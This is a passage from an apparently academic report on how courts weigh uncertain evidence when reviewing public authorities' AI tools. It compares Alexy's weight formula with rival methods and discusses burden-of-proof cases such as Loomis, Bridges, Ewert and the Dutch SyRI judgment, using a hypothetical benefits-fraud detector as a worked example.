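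This protection has limits. If the evidence clearly favours moderate harm over serious harm, the office can enter "moderate" and apply the discount for uncertainty. The rule also applies to the aim, so if a vendor makes a large benefit seem as plausible as a small one, the large one is used in the calculation. In the cannabis case, the rule would have required the legislature to assume the greater danger.

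Alexy objects to choosing between equally well-supported premises by their content, because the content already enters the formula through I. His approach keeps the steps of the argument separate, but it gives a deployer even more discretion. An office allowed to choose between light and serious harm would choose light and then halve its value for uncertainty, so W would be (1 × ½) ÷ (2 × ½) = ½. Parliament may deserve this kind of choice, but it is hard to see why an office should get one by failing to collect its own figures.

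Duarte's (2026) own solution, in *Una vez más*, is to stop multiplying intensity by reliability and to treat the two laws of balancing as separate limits, both of which a measure must respect. The gain must be at least as great as the loss, and so must the certainty of the premises. On the nine-step scale, a measure with a loss of 64 and a gain of 32 fails the first limit, however good the evidence. A measure with a loss of 32 and a certainty of 16 fails the second, however great the gain.

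A three-step version would rate certainty at 1, 2 or 4, with plausible premises at 2. The next table compares the three methods when the benefit is as great as the harm but only plausible.

| Method | Moderate harm, established | Moderate harm, only plausible | Serious harm, established | Serious harm, only plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexy's formula | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Discount for the benefit only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
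| Duarte's two limits | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

An office gains by leaving the harm unmeasured only under Alexy's formula. Duarte's version is more lenient than Alexy's where the harm is moderate and established, but it removes that advantage where claimants have the most to lose. It does so because certainty covers the premises about both gains and losses, so uncertainty about either counts against the measure.

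In *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, Silva Sampaio (2026) doubts whether one can compare an amount of certainty with an amount of loss. He also suggests that uncertainty may belong at an earlier stage, when the values that go into the formula are justified. This is probably the better approach for AI systems. The benefits office would have to explain why "moderate" is the right word when the detector may flag anywhere from 1,980 to 9,900 honest people, instead of entering "moderate" and halving it. If the upper end of that range would be "serious", the office must either show that it is unlikely or accept the higher value.

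### Whether the two sides can be compared

All of these methods assume that someone can place a harm to claimants and a benefit to the public on the same scale. Many critics deny this. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that the interests judges are supposed to balance often have no common measure, though he doesn't conclude that judges should refuse to decide such cases. Stavros Tsakyrakis criticised proportionality in 2009 for presenting moral choices as neutral measurements. In *Structuring balancing within rational standards?*, Gorzoni counts him among those who deny that competing rights share a common unit, and describes the related worry that talk of weight suggests a precision nobody has.

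Alexy answers an earlier version of this objection, in which the American scholar Alexander Aleinikoff complained that balancing compares apples and oranges. Alexy replies that an insult and an order to pay 12,000 marks may have nothing in common as facts, but judges can compare how important each is from the point of view of the constitution. A shared point of view and some scale, however rough, are enough for this. People will still disagree about what the constitution requires, but he thinks they couldn't argue about it rationally if each were right from their own standpoint.

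This answer is convincing for extreme cases. Hardly anyone would deny that printing a health warning on a cigarette packet burdens the manufacturer less than smoking harms the public. The answer helps the benefits office much less, because two officials who both accept the constitution's point of view may still disagree on whether several thousand wrongful flags are a light or a moderate harm. In the office's case with established harm and a plausible benefit, rating the harm as moderate instead of light changes W from 1 to 2.

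Gorzoni argues that even a stalemate is evidence against the critics, since nobody can find two things equal without comparing them. But with only three steps, a stalemate may result from the coarseness of the scale. Suppose the harm is at the top of the moderate range and the benefit is at the bottom. On the three-step scale both are 2, so W is 1. On the nine-step scale they are 32 and 8, so W is 4 and the detector is disproportionate. As Borowski notes, stalemates become more frequent as the scale gets coarser, and each one leaves the authority free to act.

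A further objection is that the numbers are just judgements in another form. Alexy largely accepts this but doesn't regard it as a defect. The numbers represent judgements about intensity, importance and reliability, which are the real premises. He says legal deduction has the same limit, because a logical scheme can't justify its own premises either. The formula is useful because it lists the premises that need justification. For example, if nobody has produced any evidence of the benefit, a judge will notice this when assigning a value to Rⱼ.

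That defence is good as long as the premises on both sides are equally reliable. W then depends only on which side has the higher grade, so any rising series of numbers gives the same winner. Gorzoni therefore defends the scale as ordinal, meaning that it ranks things without measuring the distance between them.

The defence fails when reliability differs between the two sides, because the result then depends on the particular numbers. If light, moderate and serious had values of 1, 2 and 3 in the cannabis case, their order would be the same, but W would be 2 ÷ (3 × ½) = 1.33 and the ban would be unconstitutional. If the original scale were kept but plausible premises had a value of 0.4 instead of ½, W would be 1.25 and the ban would again be unconstitutional. Alexy's argument for letting the weight of a right rise steeply doesn't show that a plausible premise is worth exactly half as much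 as a reliable one.

Silva Sampaio raises a similar problem against Duarte, arguing that precise numerical scales bring back the objection that the two sides can't be compared. Borowski's *On Apples and Oranges* also discusses whether Alexy's scale is closer to a ranking or to a measurement. The scale has to be more than a ranking if it is used for balancing under uncertainty. A court can still use the formula as a checklist, but it shouldn't rely on a result that would change with slightly different numbers.

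### Expected value and a range of error rates

Decision theorists usually handle uncertainty by calculating an expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For the benefits office, suppose the best estimates have a probability of 50% and the best and worst cases have 25% each.

| Case | Probability | Honest claimants flagged | Frauds found | Extra frauds found, compared with caseworkers |
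|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 25% | 1,980 | 900 | 600 |
| Middle | 50% | 4,950 | 800 | 500 |
| Worst | 25% | 9,900 | 600 | 300 |
| Expected | | 5,445 | 775 | 475 |

The expected number of wrongful flags, 5,445, is higher than the best estimate of 4,950 because the range extends further above that estimate than below it. So in this example uncertainty increases the weight of the harm, whereas Alexy's formula would halve it.

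Leaving aside the honest people whom caseworkers would also have bothered, the detector is worth using only if catching one more fraud justifies about eleven and a half wrongful flags (5,445 ÷ 475). Whether it does is a value judgement that testing cannot settle. Expected-value reasoning therefore needs a more exact comparison than Alexy's formula does, and anyone who thinks that even three grades are too many will like it less. But it gives people a figure to argue about, whereas under the weight formula the same judgement is hidden in the decision to call both sides moderate.

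Expected-value reasoning also gives the office a reason to measure harm. Suppose it decides that catching one extra fraud is worth 12 wrongful flags. Using the detector then has an expected net benefit equivalent to avoiding 255 wrongful flags, but in the worst case it has a net loss equivalent to 6,300. If the office tests the detector first and switches it off in that case, the expected net benefit rises to 1,830. The test is therefore worth 1,575 wrongful flags, and the office should run it unless it costs more than that. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it properly.

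The calculation also has weaknesses. It gives the worst case a probability of 25%, but nobody knows that this is right. If the probabilities were 40% for the worst case, 40% for the middle case and 20% for the best, the detector would have an expected net loss of 1,056 wrongful flags. Using Alexy's formula requires less knowledge, because the user needs to say only that the premises are plausible. The expected total is also the same whether the wrongful flags are spread across all claimants or fall mostly on people born abroad, although a court would want to grade the second situation as more serious.

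### Small chances of grave harm

The methods differ most when a harm is grave but unlikely. Suppose one in a thousand wrongly flagged claimants loses their home because the office stops their payments. With 5,445 wrongful flags, about five people would be evicted. Expected-value reasoning adds those evictions to the other harm.

Alexy's formula has no symbol for probability. R measures how good the evidence is, not how likely the harm is. The two are independent, since excellent records can support an estimate that one person in a thousand will be harmed, and a claim that half of all flagged people suffer can be a guess. If the office rates eviction as a serious harm supported by reliable evidence, it treats a rare event as though it happened to everyone. If it sets Rᵢ at ¼ because eviction is rare, it confuses rarity with poor evidence and gives a risk of one in a thousand the same value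 as one in a million. The office has to include the probability in the intensity, Iᵢ, but the formula has no rule for doing so.

The scale also limits how much a very grave harm can count. On the three-step version, nothing can score above 4, so a disaster with only weak evidence behind it scores 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as a well-established light harm. A well-established moderate benefit would outweigh it. An expected-value calculation has no such ceiling, so a 1% chance of a harm a thousand times as great as the benefit is decisive.

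*Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* criticises the second law of balancing for neglecting potential catastrophes of unknown scale and probability. The early lockdowns would probably have failed under this law because they severely restricted liberty on uncertain premises. In the formula, a serious interference for an aim of the highest importance gives a W of 2 if the premises are plausible and 4 if they are only not evidently false. The article suggests first considering the probability of the threat, the extent of the damage and the reliability of the premises. A high value for one would allow lower values for the others. On this approach, the lockdowns in Italy and Spain might have been legitimate from the start. A smoking ban to fight the virus would not have been, because the evidence was weak and the likely gain was small.

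The suggestion handles emergencies better, but a deployer could misuse it. If a threat is terrible enough, even a tiny probability of it may seem to justify scanning everyone, and nobody can easily disprove a probability that small. An opponent could use the same reasoning to block almost any AI system by describing a sufficiently terrible accident.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this problem in a 2006 case that Gorzoni analyses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia obtained data on about 5.2 million people and searched it for possible terrorists, looking for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who had studied in Germany and came from certain countries. A Moroccan student who fitted the description complained to the court.

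The judges accepted a sliding scale. The graver the threatened harm and the milder the interference, the less probable the harm needs to be and the fewer facts the police need. This part of the reasoning resembles an expected-value calculation. But the judges also held that an interference this intense required a concrete danger supported by facts, however grave the threat. The lower courts had relied on the general threat of terrorism after the attacks, and the judges held that this was not enough to justify the search.

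## Who has to produce the missing evidence

The German judges in the 2006 search case required facts showing a concrete danger, and nobody had supplied any. When the disputed measure is an AI system, the missing fact is often an error rate that only the deployer or the vendor could measure. If neither has measured it or will reveal it, the court must still decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses.

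### How the burden decides a case

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence leaves the question open, that party loses. Who has the burden can therefore decide the whole case if nobody has tested the AI system thoroughly, but hardly matters otherwise.

Suppose a claimant born abroad suspects that the benefits office's detector wrongly flags people like her far more often than people born in the country. The office has never checked, and she knows only that the detector flagged her. Judges have dealt with this kind of missing evidence in three ways. Some require the claimant to show the fault, and she would lose because her one case can't show how often the detector wrongly flags each group. Others require the authority to show that it looked for the fault. The office would then lose, even if a later test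 found that the detector treats both groups alike. A court may also hold secrecy against the authority, so an office that won't explain its detector can't expect the judges to take its word.

These rules give the office different incentives to test. If the claimant has to show the fault, the office wins without a test, and running one could only give her the figures she lacks. Alexy's formula gives the office a similar reason not to test. A duty to investigate removes that reason, but it costs money and can penalize an office whose detector is harmless. Holding secrecy against the office encourages it to disclose what it knows, but gives it less reason to measure anything new.

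In fundamental rights cases, courts usually split the burden of proof. The claimant has to show an interference, and the authority then has to justify it. A missing error rate can therefore hurt either side, depending on whether the court needs it to establish the interference or its justification.

### A secret score with warnings

In *Loomis*, the missing evidence hurt the defendant. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while he said he had driven it only afterwards. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with similar people. The report rated Loomis a high risk, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The developer would not disclose the algorithm, which he considered a trade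 secret. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) adds that he had not designed the tool for sentencing.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the tool had calculated it. The legal question was due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. All seven judges ruled against him. They reasoned that he could see the scores and check the criminal record and questionnaire answers behind them, and that earlier studies had found the tool reasonably accurate. The sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors.

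A defendant who sees the inputs to his score can correct a mistake in his criminal record. But as *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains, he can't tell whether the score is high because of something he did, because of the group the tool assigns him to, or because the developer built the tool using data on people unlike the defendants in Wisconsin.

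The judges recognised some of these problems. The written warnings that must accompany a score mention that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on group data and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the judges also noted concerns about how the risk factors correlate with race. The warnings give the sentencing judge reason to be careful, but they don't indicate whether the score is probably too high or too low. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

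### The equality duty in *Bridges*

Section 149 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Edward Bridges relied on this duty, and on his right to private life, when he challenged the use of facial recognition in Cardiff. He complained that South Wales Police had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he didn't claim that it was. Research had already shown that such software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often.

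The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument, because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. The Court of Appeal replied that this reasoning was backwards, since the duty exists to make authorities look for such evidence. Parliament replaced an early version of the duty, which applied only to local authorities, with a broader one after the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police. The older law dealt mainly with discrimination that somebody could prove, whereas the broader duty requires an authority to consider a policy's effects in advance, even if the policy looks neutral.

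The police relied partly on an analysis by one of their own officers, Dominic Edgell. He had reviewed the 290 alerts that the system produced between the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff and June 2018. Of these, 82 were true matches and 208 were false.

| | Alerts | True | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
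| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell attributed the higher figure for women partly to two women whose features were so generic that many faces resembled theirs. He also found that 98% of the true matches and 98.5% of the false ones were "white north European". He concluded from this that he had seen no bias.

The Court of Appeal rejected the analysis because it covered only people who had triggered an alert. Comparing the risk of a false alert for women and men requires dividing the false alerts for each sex by the number of people of that sex who walked past. Without those numbers, Edgell's figures fit equally well with almost no difference between the sexes and with a large one. If the cameras had scanned 60,000 men and 40,000 women, both sexes would have had a false alert about once in every 480 faces. If they had scanned 80,000 men and 20,000 women, the rate for women would have been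 2.7 times the rate for men.

The figures on ethnicity have the same defect. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white north Europeans. If such people made up 1.5% of the passers-by, their risk of a false alert was average, but if they made up 0.5%, it was three times the average. Three cases would be too few for a reliable rate even if the police had counted everyone.

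The police had no such count because the system deleted the data of everyone who did not match. Deletion makes the scan less intrusive, but it removes the figures that would show bias. The judges accepted that the police could not recover this information, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias, which the police needed to test for, and that Edgell was not an expert on the technical side.

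A police force can gather the missing evidence without keeping the faces of passers-by. It can test the software on volunteers, or commission a laboratory test, as the Metropolitan Police later did. It could also station someone beside the camera to count roughly how many people pass.

### Human checks and the supplier's assurances

The police also pointed out that nobody was stopped unless an officer agreed with the match, which the High Court had considered an important failsafe. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The duty concerns what an authority finds out before and while it acts, so a check on individual matches doesn't fulfil it. People also make mistakes, and English judges have long warned juries that a witness may wrongly identify someone, especially a stranger. Even if officers caught nine in ten false alerts in every group, a group with three times the rate of false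 alerts would still have three times the rate of mistaken stops.

The third defence came from Paul Roberts, a senior employee of the supplier, who said that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide spectrum of ethnicities. He would not release the exact composition, scale or sources of the training data, which he said were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, the computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, answered that nobody could rule out bias on that basis. He conceded that he couldn't say whether the software was biased, because he hadn't seen the data either.

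The judges declined to decide which of the two was right. They thought the company's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but it didn't release the police from a duty they could not legally delegate. The police had never checked for bias themselves or had anyone independent do so, and they obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit.

Both experts concentrated on the training data, which is an indirect way to look for bias. How balanced a training set is doesn't establish whether the software's error rates are equal. Running the finished software on a large set of labelled faces would have tested for bias more directly, without revealing anything about how the company had trained it.

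The Court of Appeal accepted that the duty doesn't require the impossible, but an authority has to take reasonable steps to find out what it doesn't know, even during a trial. South Wales Police had not done all they reasonably could, so they had broken the law whether or not the software was biased.

This has no bearing on proportionality, since the same judges considered the two deployments proportionate. An authority that tests its software, finds a difference between groups, considers it seriously and goes ahead may have fulfilled the equality duty, because the duty covers how the authority decides and lets it choose how much weight to give each factor. The authority might still lose under the separate ban on discrimination, or because the unequal errors make the deployment disproportionate.

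### Risk tools for Indigenous prisoners

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) involved similar evidence but produced opposite results because the prisoner brought two kinds of claim. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. The prison service used five tools to assess whether prisoners were psychopaths or likely to commit further violent or sexual crimes. The results had influenced decisions on his security classification, parole and escorted absences. The developers had created and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people.

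The trial judge largely accepted the evidence of Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert. Hart thought it more likely than not that the tools worked differently to some degree for Indigenous people, but he couldn't say whether the effect was tolerable or profound. An expert for the government testified that the tools were valid for everyone, but the judge found her evidence of little help.

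The prison service has a statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that Ewert could win only by showing that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed. They held that he had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice meant giving some reason to doubt the tools, but not that the tools were inaccurate.

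The service failed because it had known of the concerns since 2000 and had done no research on these five tools, though such research was feasible, if challenging. It had studied other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. The government argued that the tools were valuable because they were more objective than a clinician's impression. The majority answered that this made it more important to check them. If the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to investigate whether, and how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the result, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them.

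The majority also pointed out that a biased tool may err in either direction. If it overestimates the danger, the service may hold Indigenous prisoners in needlessly harsh conditions. If it underestimates the danger, the public is less safe. The service therefore needed the research for its own purposes too.

All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that the tools arbitrarily restricted his liberty, he had to prove that their use on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with the government's objective. Hart's evidence fell far short of proving this, because a tool can work less well for one group and still be of some use. The equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

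The test for arbitrariness resembles the suitability step of proportionality, except that the prisoner has the burden of proof. Under the proportionality test in *Oakes*, a Canadian government has to justify limiting a right, but only after the claimant proves that the right was limited. Ewert didn't prove this, so the court didn't reach the proportionality test. The missing research therefore supported his claim under the statute but left him unable to prove his constitutional claim.

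Two judges dissented on the statutory claim because they read the statute as requiring accurate records, such as a correct note of a test score, but not research into whether the test works. Their reading shows how much the result depended on one sentence of legislation. A prisoner in a country without a similar provision might have only the constitutional claims and lose the case.

In *Loomis*, as in the Canadian case, nobody had validated the risk tool on the relevant population. The Canadian prison service had to do the research, but Wisconsin's courts could keep using the score if they attached a warning that the research was missing.

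### A fraud detector the court could not inspect

The Hague District Court (2020) applied proportionality to SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for tax, benefit and labour law fraud. Civil society organisations had sued, relying on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how a SyRI project worked. The participating authorities chose a risk model and sent their files to the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with the model. The Bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the welfare ministry, which examined them further. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data. One published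 example of a risk indicator was a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year.

The government kept the risk model, the comparison algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret. It told the court that SyRI was not self-learning and merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. Each indicator earned points, with rarer ones earning more, and a total above a threshold produced a potential hit. The Hague District Court found that it couldn't check this account because the state had supplied neither the model nor any other objectively verifiable information. The judges were still willing to assume that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, nevertheless describe it as based on machine learning, so even specialists may disagree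 about what kind of system it was.

Missing evidence counted against the claimants, rather than the state, on whether SyRI worked and whether a milder measure would be enough. The claimants argued that the projects had produced no results, but the judges held that the state did not have to establish SyRI's effectiveness in advance. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify action, citing undisputed estimates that included at least half a billion euros in welfare fraud. When the claimants suggested checking applications more strictly at the start, the judges replied that the claimants had not supplied enough facts to show that this would remove the need for SyRI.

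The secrecy counted against the state at the balancing stage. A report on someone could stay on file for two years, and the authorities had no duty to inform the person. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background. The state said its inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges could not see the indicators or the validation, so they could not tell whether anyone had dealt with that risk. The judges concluded that the law was not transparent and verifiable enough to strike a fair balance. A human check for errors did not change this, because the final selection was secret too.

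The judges also criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project. They did not decide whether the law was clear enough to pass the legality test. Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that the judgment is final because the government did not appeal.

The government feared that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This fear is reasonable for some indicators, since a fraudster who knew that the office looked for sudden jumps in a bank balance could spread out the deposits. But it hardly applies to error rates. If the benefits office announced that only 14% of the claims its detector flags are fraudulent, nobody would learn how to avoid a flag. It also doesn't explain why a court or an independent examiner couldn't see the indicators in confidence. The judges left this option open, because they objected to secrecy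 without legal safeguards to make up for it.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution against drawing broad conclusions about automated fraud detection from the ruling, because it depends on the circumstances of the case. The judges did not condemn risk profiling itself. A system that used less data, published its indicators or allowed outside inspection might pass, even with the same error rates.

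### Which rulings applied proportionality

| Ruling | Legal question | Missing fact | Who lost because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Was the sentencing procedure fair? | How the tool calculates scores and how well it works in Wisconsin | The defendant |
| *Bridges*, equality duty | Did the police properly consider possible discrimination? | Error rates by sex and ethnicity | The police |
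| *Ewert*, statutory claim | Did the prison service take all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy? | Whether the tools work for Indigenous prisoners | The prison service |
| *Ewert*, constitutional claims | Did the tools infringe his rights? | Whether the tools work for Indigenous prisoners | The prisoner |
| SyRI | Was the interference with private life proportionate? | The risk model and its validation | The state |

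Only the SyRI judgment used proportionality, and it did so without an error rate or any finding that the system was inaccurate. The other rulings offer no guidance on balancing, but a duty to investigate can still affect a later proportionality case. An authority that has investigated will have figures for the court to weigh, without which it may be unable to justify the interference.

### Making the authority test

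In *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see *Bridges*, *Ewert* and the SyRI judgment as part of a trend of courts placing the burden of testing on government. They support this because the people affected rarely have the data, expertise or money to test a system themselves. In their reading, once claimants raise a credible risk of discrimination, the authority has to examine the system rigorously or engage an independent expert.

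Courts have begun to expect the authority to produce the missing evidence, but the trend is narrow. The rulings against the authorities in *Bridges* and *Ewert* each depended on a statute that required the authority to inform itself, and on the constitutional claims in *Ewert*, the court left the claimant to produce the evidence. In the SyRI case, the judges counted secrecy against the state but did not require it to prove that the system worked.

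Maxwell and Tomlinson also lean towards applying the same strict standard to a new kind of algorithm, where nobody has yet found bias in similar systems. This seems right, because if authorities only had to investigate once there was a credible suspicion of bias, an unstudied technology would get less scrutiny than a well-studied one. An authority could start with a basic check of any system that can seriously affect people, and investigate further if the check finds a problem.

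Yeung and Harkens go further, arguing that an authority should not use a criminal justice tool unless it can demonstrate that the tool complies with human rights law and the authority's other legal duties. They note that nobody had systematically evaluated whether SyRI achieved its purpose. The same was true of the London police's database of suspected gang members and of HART, a tool that police in Durham used to help decide who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Their rule would close the gap the Dutch judges left by not requiring proof of effectiveness. But if applied rigidly, it could also block a useful tool with mild effects because nobody can measure a fact needed to justify it.

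The usual objection to such duties is their cost, which depends on the size of the fault one wants to find. South Wales Police had no count of passers-by, but the benefits office holds a file on every claimant and could compare how often the detector flags people born in the country and people born abroad. If the detector had the unequal error rates from this report's first example, and 1% of each group committed fraud, it would flag about 3% of the first group and 21% of the second. Fraud could not explain that gap, because nearly everyone in both groups is honest. If the office doesn't record where people were born, it can ask a few hundred claimants.

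Small differences take much larger samples to detect. Telling a false positive rate of 5% from one of 6% would take roughly 8,000 honest claimants in each group, which a small town may not have. A duty to take reasonable steps can allow for this by requiring every office to make the small comparison and leaving the large study to the vendor or a national body that can test the product for all its buyers.

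### Access to evidence held by vendors

Even a claimant who can afford an expert may have nothing for the expert to examine. In American litigation over AI, Cen and colleagues explain, a company can object that the claimant hasn't shown why she needs access to its system, which she can't show without access. If she overcomes that objection, the company may invoke trade secrets, its users' privacy or the cost of producing the material. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", meaning that a private party controls the evidence a claimant needs to justify access to it.

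Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 Californian case, *Chubbs*, the judges thought that published descriptions of the method and validation studies gave the defence enough information. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that the developer, who had a financial interest in the program, had written six of the seven validation studies himself.

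The New Jersey defence was helped by an earlier audit of FST, a similar program. Another court had ordered the release of FST's source code, and the audit found that the program left out some of the genetic data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The published method had not revealed this. Access in one case made it easier to justify access in the next, but whoever sought the first order had to win it without such evidence.

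Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their code, because a company that had to give it to everyone its product had flagged could lose its investment and might stop selling to public authorities. But Cen and colleagues observe that one kind of access can often replace another. If a claimant wants to know whether a fraud detector treats foreign-born people worse, an expert can submit thousands of matched test claims that differ only in country of birth, without seeing any code. Such tests may miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases, as the FST audit shows.

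They propose a test in three steps for American pretrial disputes. The court first asks whether the claimant lacks the evidence to prove her case and could prove it with the company's access. If so, it compares the access she requests with a baseline, the minimum she would need to reproduce the elements of her claim:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

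The benefit is roughly what the claimant would spend to obtain equivalent access herself. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. If the request passes, the company may propose something safer that serves the same purpose, or accept an adverse inference, which allows the court to assume that the withheld evidence would have hurt the company. Cen and colleagues call this comparison a measure of proportionality, but they mean the American rule that producing evidence shouldn't cost more than the case warrants, not the four questions about rights.

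Suppose test access to the detector is worth €200,000 to the claimant and carries a 1% chance of exposing a secret worth €1 million. The expected loss is €10,000, so the benefit is 20 times the expected loss. If access to the source code is worth €500,000 to her and carries a 10% chance of exposing the secret, the benefit is only 5 times the expected loss, so she gets the test access but not the code.

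That result is sensible if test access is enough, but a safer baseline has a higher ratio, which makes any further access harder to justify. If the chance of exposure through test access fell to 0.1%, the baseline ratio would be 200 and almost every further request would fail, even one she needed to rebut the company's explanation of the test results. The ratio also includes the cost of replicating the access, which may have little to do with how much the access would help her prove her case.

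Courts can order access only to evidence that still exists. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted to examine a program that displays applications to immigration officers. The government described the program as a mere display tool, and it deleted the program's spreadsheets every day. The court did not grant access to the officers' working notes either. A deployer can avoid this problem without keeping everyone's data by saving totals for each group and a copy of each software version before it deletes the rest.

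An authority usually has more power over a vendor before signing the contract than a claimant has afterwards, especially since American courts are more reluctant to order disclosure from a company that isn't a party to the case. The benefits office can refuse to buy a detector unless the contract allows independent testing, publication of the error rates and confidential inspection by a court. If the vendor refuses, the office can buy another product or keep its caseworkers.

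## How much benefit of the doubt the decision-maker gets

Some facts stay unknown even after everyone has looked for them in good faith. A government that still wants to act will usually ask judges to defer to its view of the facts. Friedman and Sangiuliano (2025) describe the resulting dilemma in *Proportionality and precaution*. If judges insist on proof, the government can never justify limiting a right to prevent a harm that is looming but hard to quantify, because it can't show that a milder measure would be less effective or that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If judges relax this demand without saying how far, they may end up accepting whatever the government asserts.

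The precautionary principle allows the state to act against serious harm before anyone has established how likely or how bad the harm is, or whether the measure will work. Lawyers knew it mainly from environmental law until governments used it to defend lockdowns and bans on gatherings during the coronavirus pandemic. But the principle sets no minimum for what a government must know, so a court that relies on it alone cannot tell a reasonable precaution from an excuse.

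### From proof to a "reasoned apprehension of harm"

Canadian judges have struggled with this dilemma for almost forty years. In *Oakes*, they asked the government for "cogent and persuasive evidence" of what would happen with and without the measure, but they relaxed this requirement within three years. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), a toy company challenged a Quebec ban on advertising aimed at children under 13. The evidence didn't show that 13 was the right age. The judges reasoned that choosing a different age would only replace one estimate with another, so they left the choice to the legislature.

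*Keegstra* (1990) concerned a teacher who made antisemitic comments to his students. The government couldn't prove that hateful statements cause later harm, but the judges allowed it to rely on reason, logic and common sense instead. In *Butler* (1992), the owner of an adult video shop challenged the obscenity laws. Researchers had not established that obscene material harms women and children, but the judges held that a "reasoned apprehension of harm" was enough.

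Governments have not always won under the relaxed standard.

| Case | What the government feared, without conclusive evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RJR-MacDonald* (1995) | A partial ban on tobacco advertising would not be enough | Law failed |
| *Thomson Newspapers* (1998) | Inaccurate polls shortly before an election would mislead voters | Law failed |
| *Harper* (2004) | Wealthy groups would dominate election advertising if they could spend freely | Law upheld |
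| *Chaoulli* (2005) | Private health insurance would weaken public health care | Law failed |
| *Bryan* (2007) | Early results from one side of the country would influence voters on the other | Law upheld |
| *Carter* (2015) | Legal assisted dying would expose vulnerable people to abuse | Law failed |

Friedman and Sangiuliano find it hard to see why the fear about polls was speculative but the fear about early results was not. They also point out that the relaxed standard has no fixed place in the proportionality test. Judges used it in *Butler* to connect the law with its aim, in a 2013 hate speech case only when considering milder measures, and in the election cases mostly as background to the whole test. They also did not settle how much evidence a government needs beyond a bare assertion. The legal scholar Guy Davidov calls this a paradox, because judges adopted deference to keep their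 own preferences out of the decision but left themselves free to choose when to defer. *Towards a theory of deference in Canadian proportionality jurisprudence* (2022), a doctoral thesis, describes the area as "undertheorized and doctrinally confused".

Judges can reach inconsistent results without starting from the outcome they want. In *Carter*, for example, the trial judge had heard evidence on both sides and found that safeguards could limit the risk of abuse, so there was less need to defer to Parliament. But a government reading these cases before it passes a law can't tell how much evidence it will need.

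The pandemic made the problem more obvious. A court in Newfoundland upheld a ban on entering the province, accepting that the public health response should "err on the side of caution" until more evidence arrived. The Manitoba Court of Appeal upheld limits on outdoor worship although scientists were unsure how much the virus spread outdoors. According to Friedman and Sangiuliano, no Canadian court pushed back against such restrictions. The restrictions may all have been justified, but passing the test is weak evidence of that if the government always passes.

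### Deference that depends on the danger

Friedman and Sangiuliano propose that judges should defer more to the government as the harm it wants to prevent becomes graver and more likely. They should defer a great deal if the harm is both grave and likely, hardly at all if it is neither, and to an intermediate degree if it is only one of the two. The government must always produce some evidence of the danger, though it may fall short of clear proof. Alexy requires more certainty as the interference with a right becomes heavier, whereas Friedman and Sangiuliano base the degree of deference on the danger.

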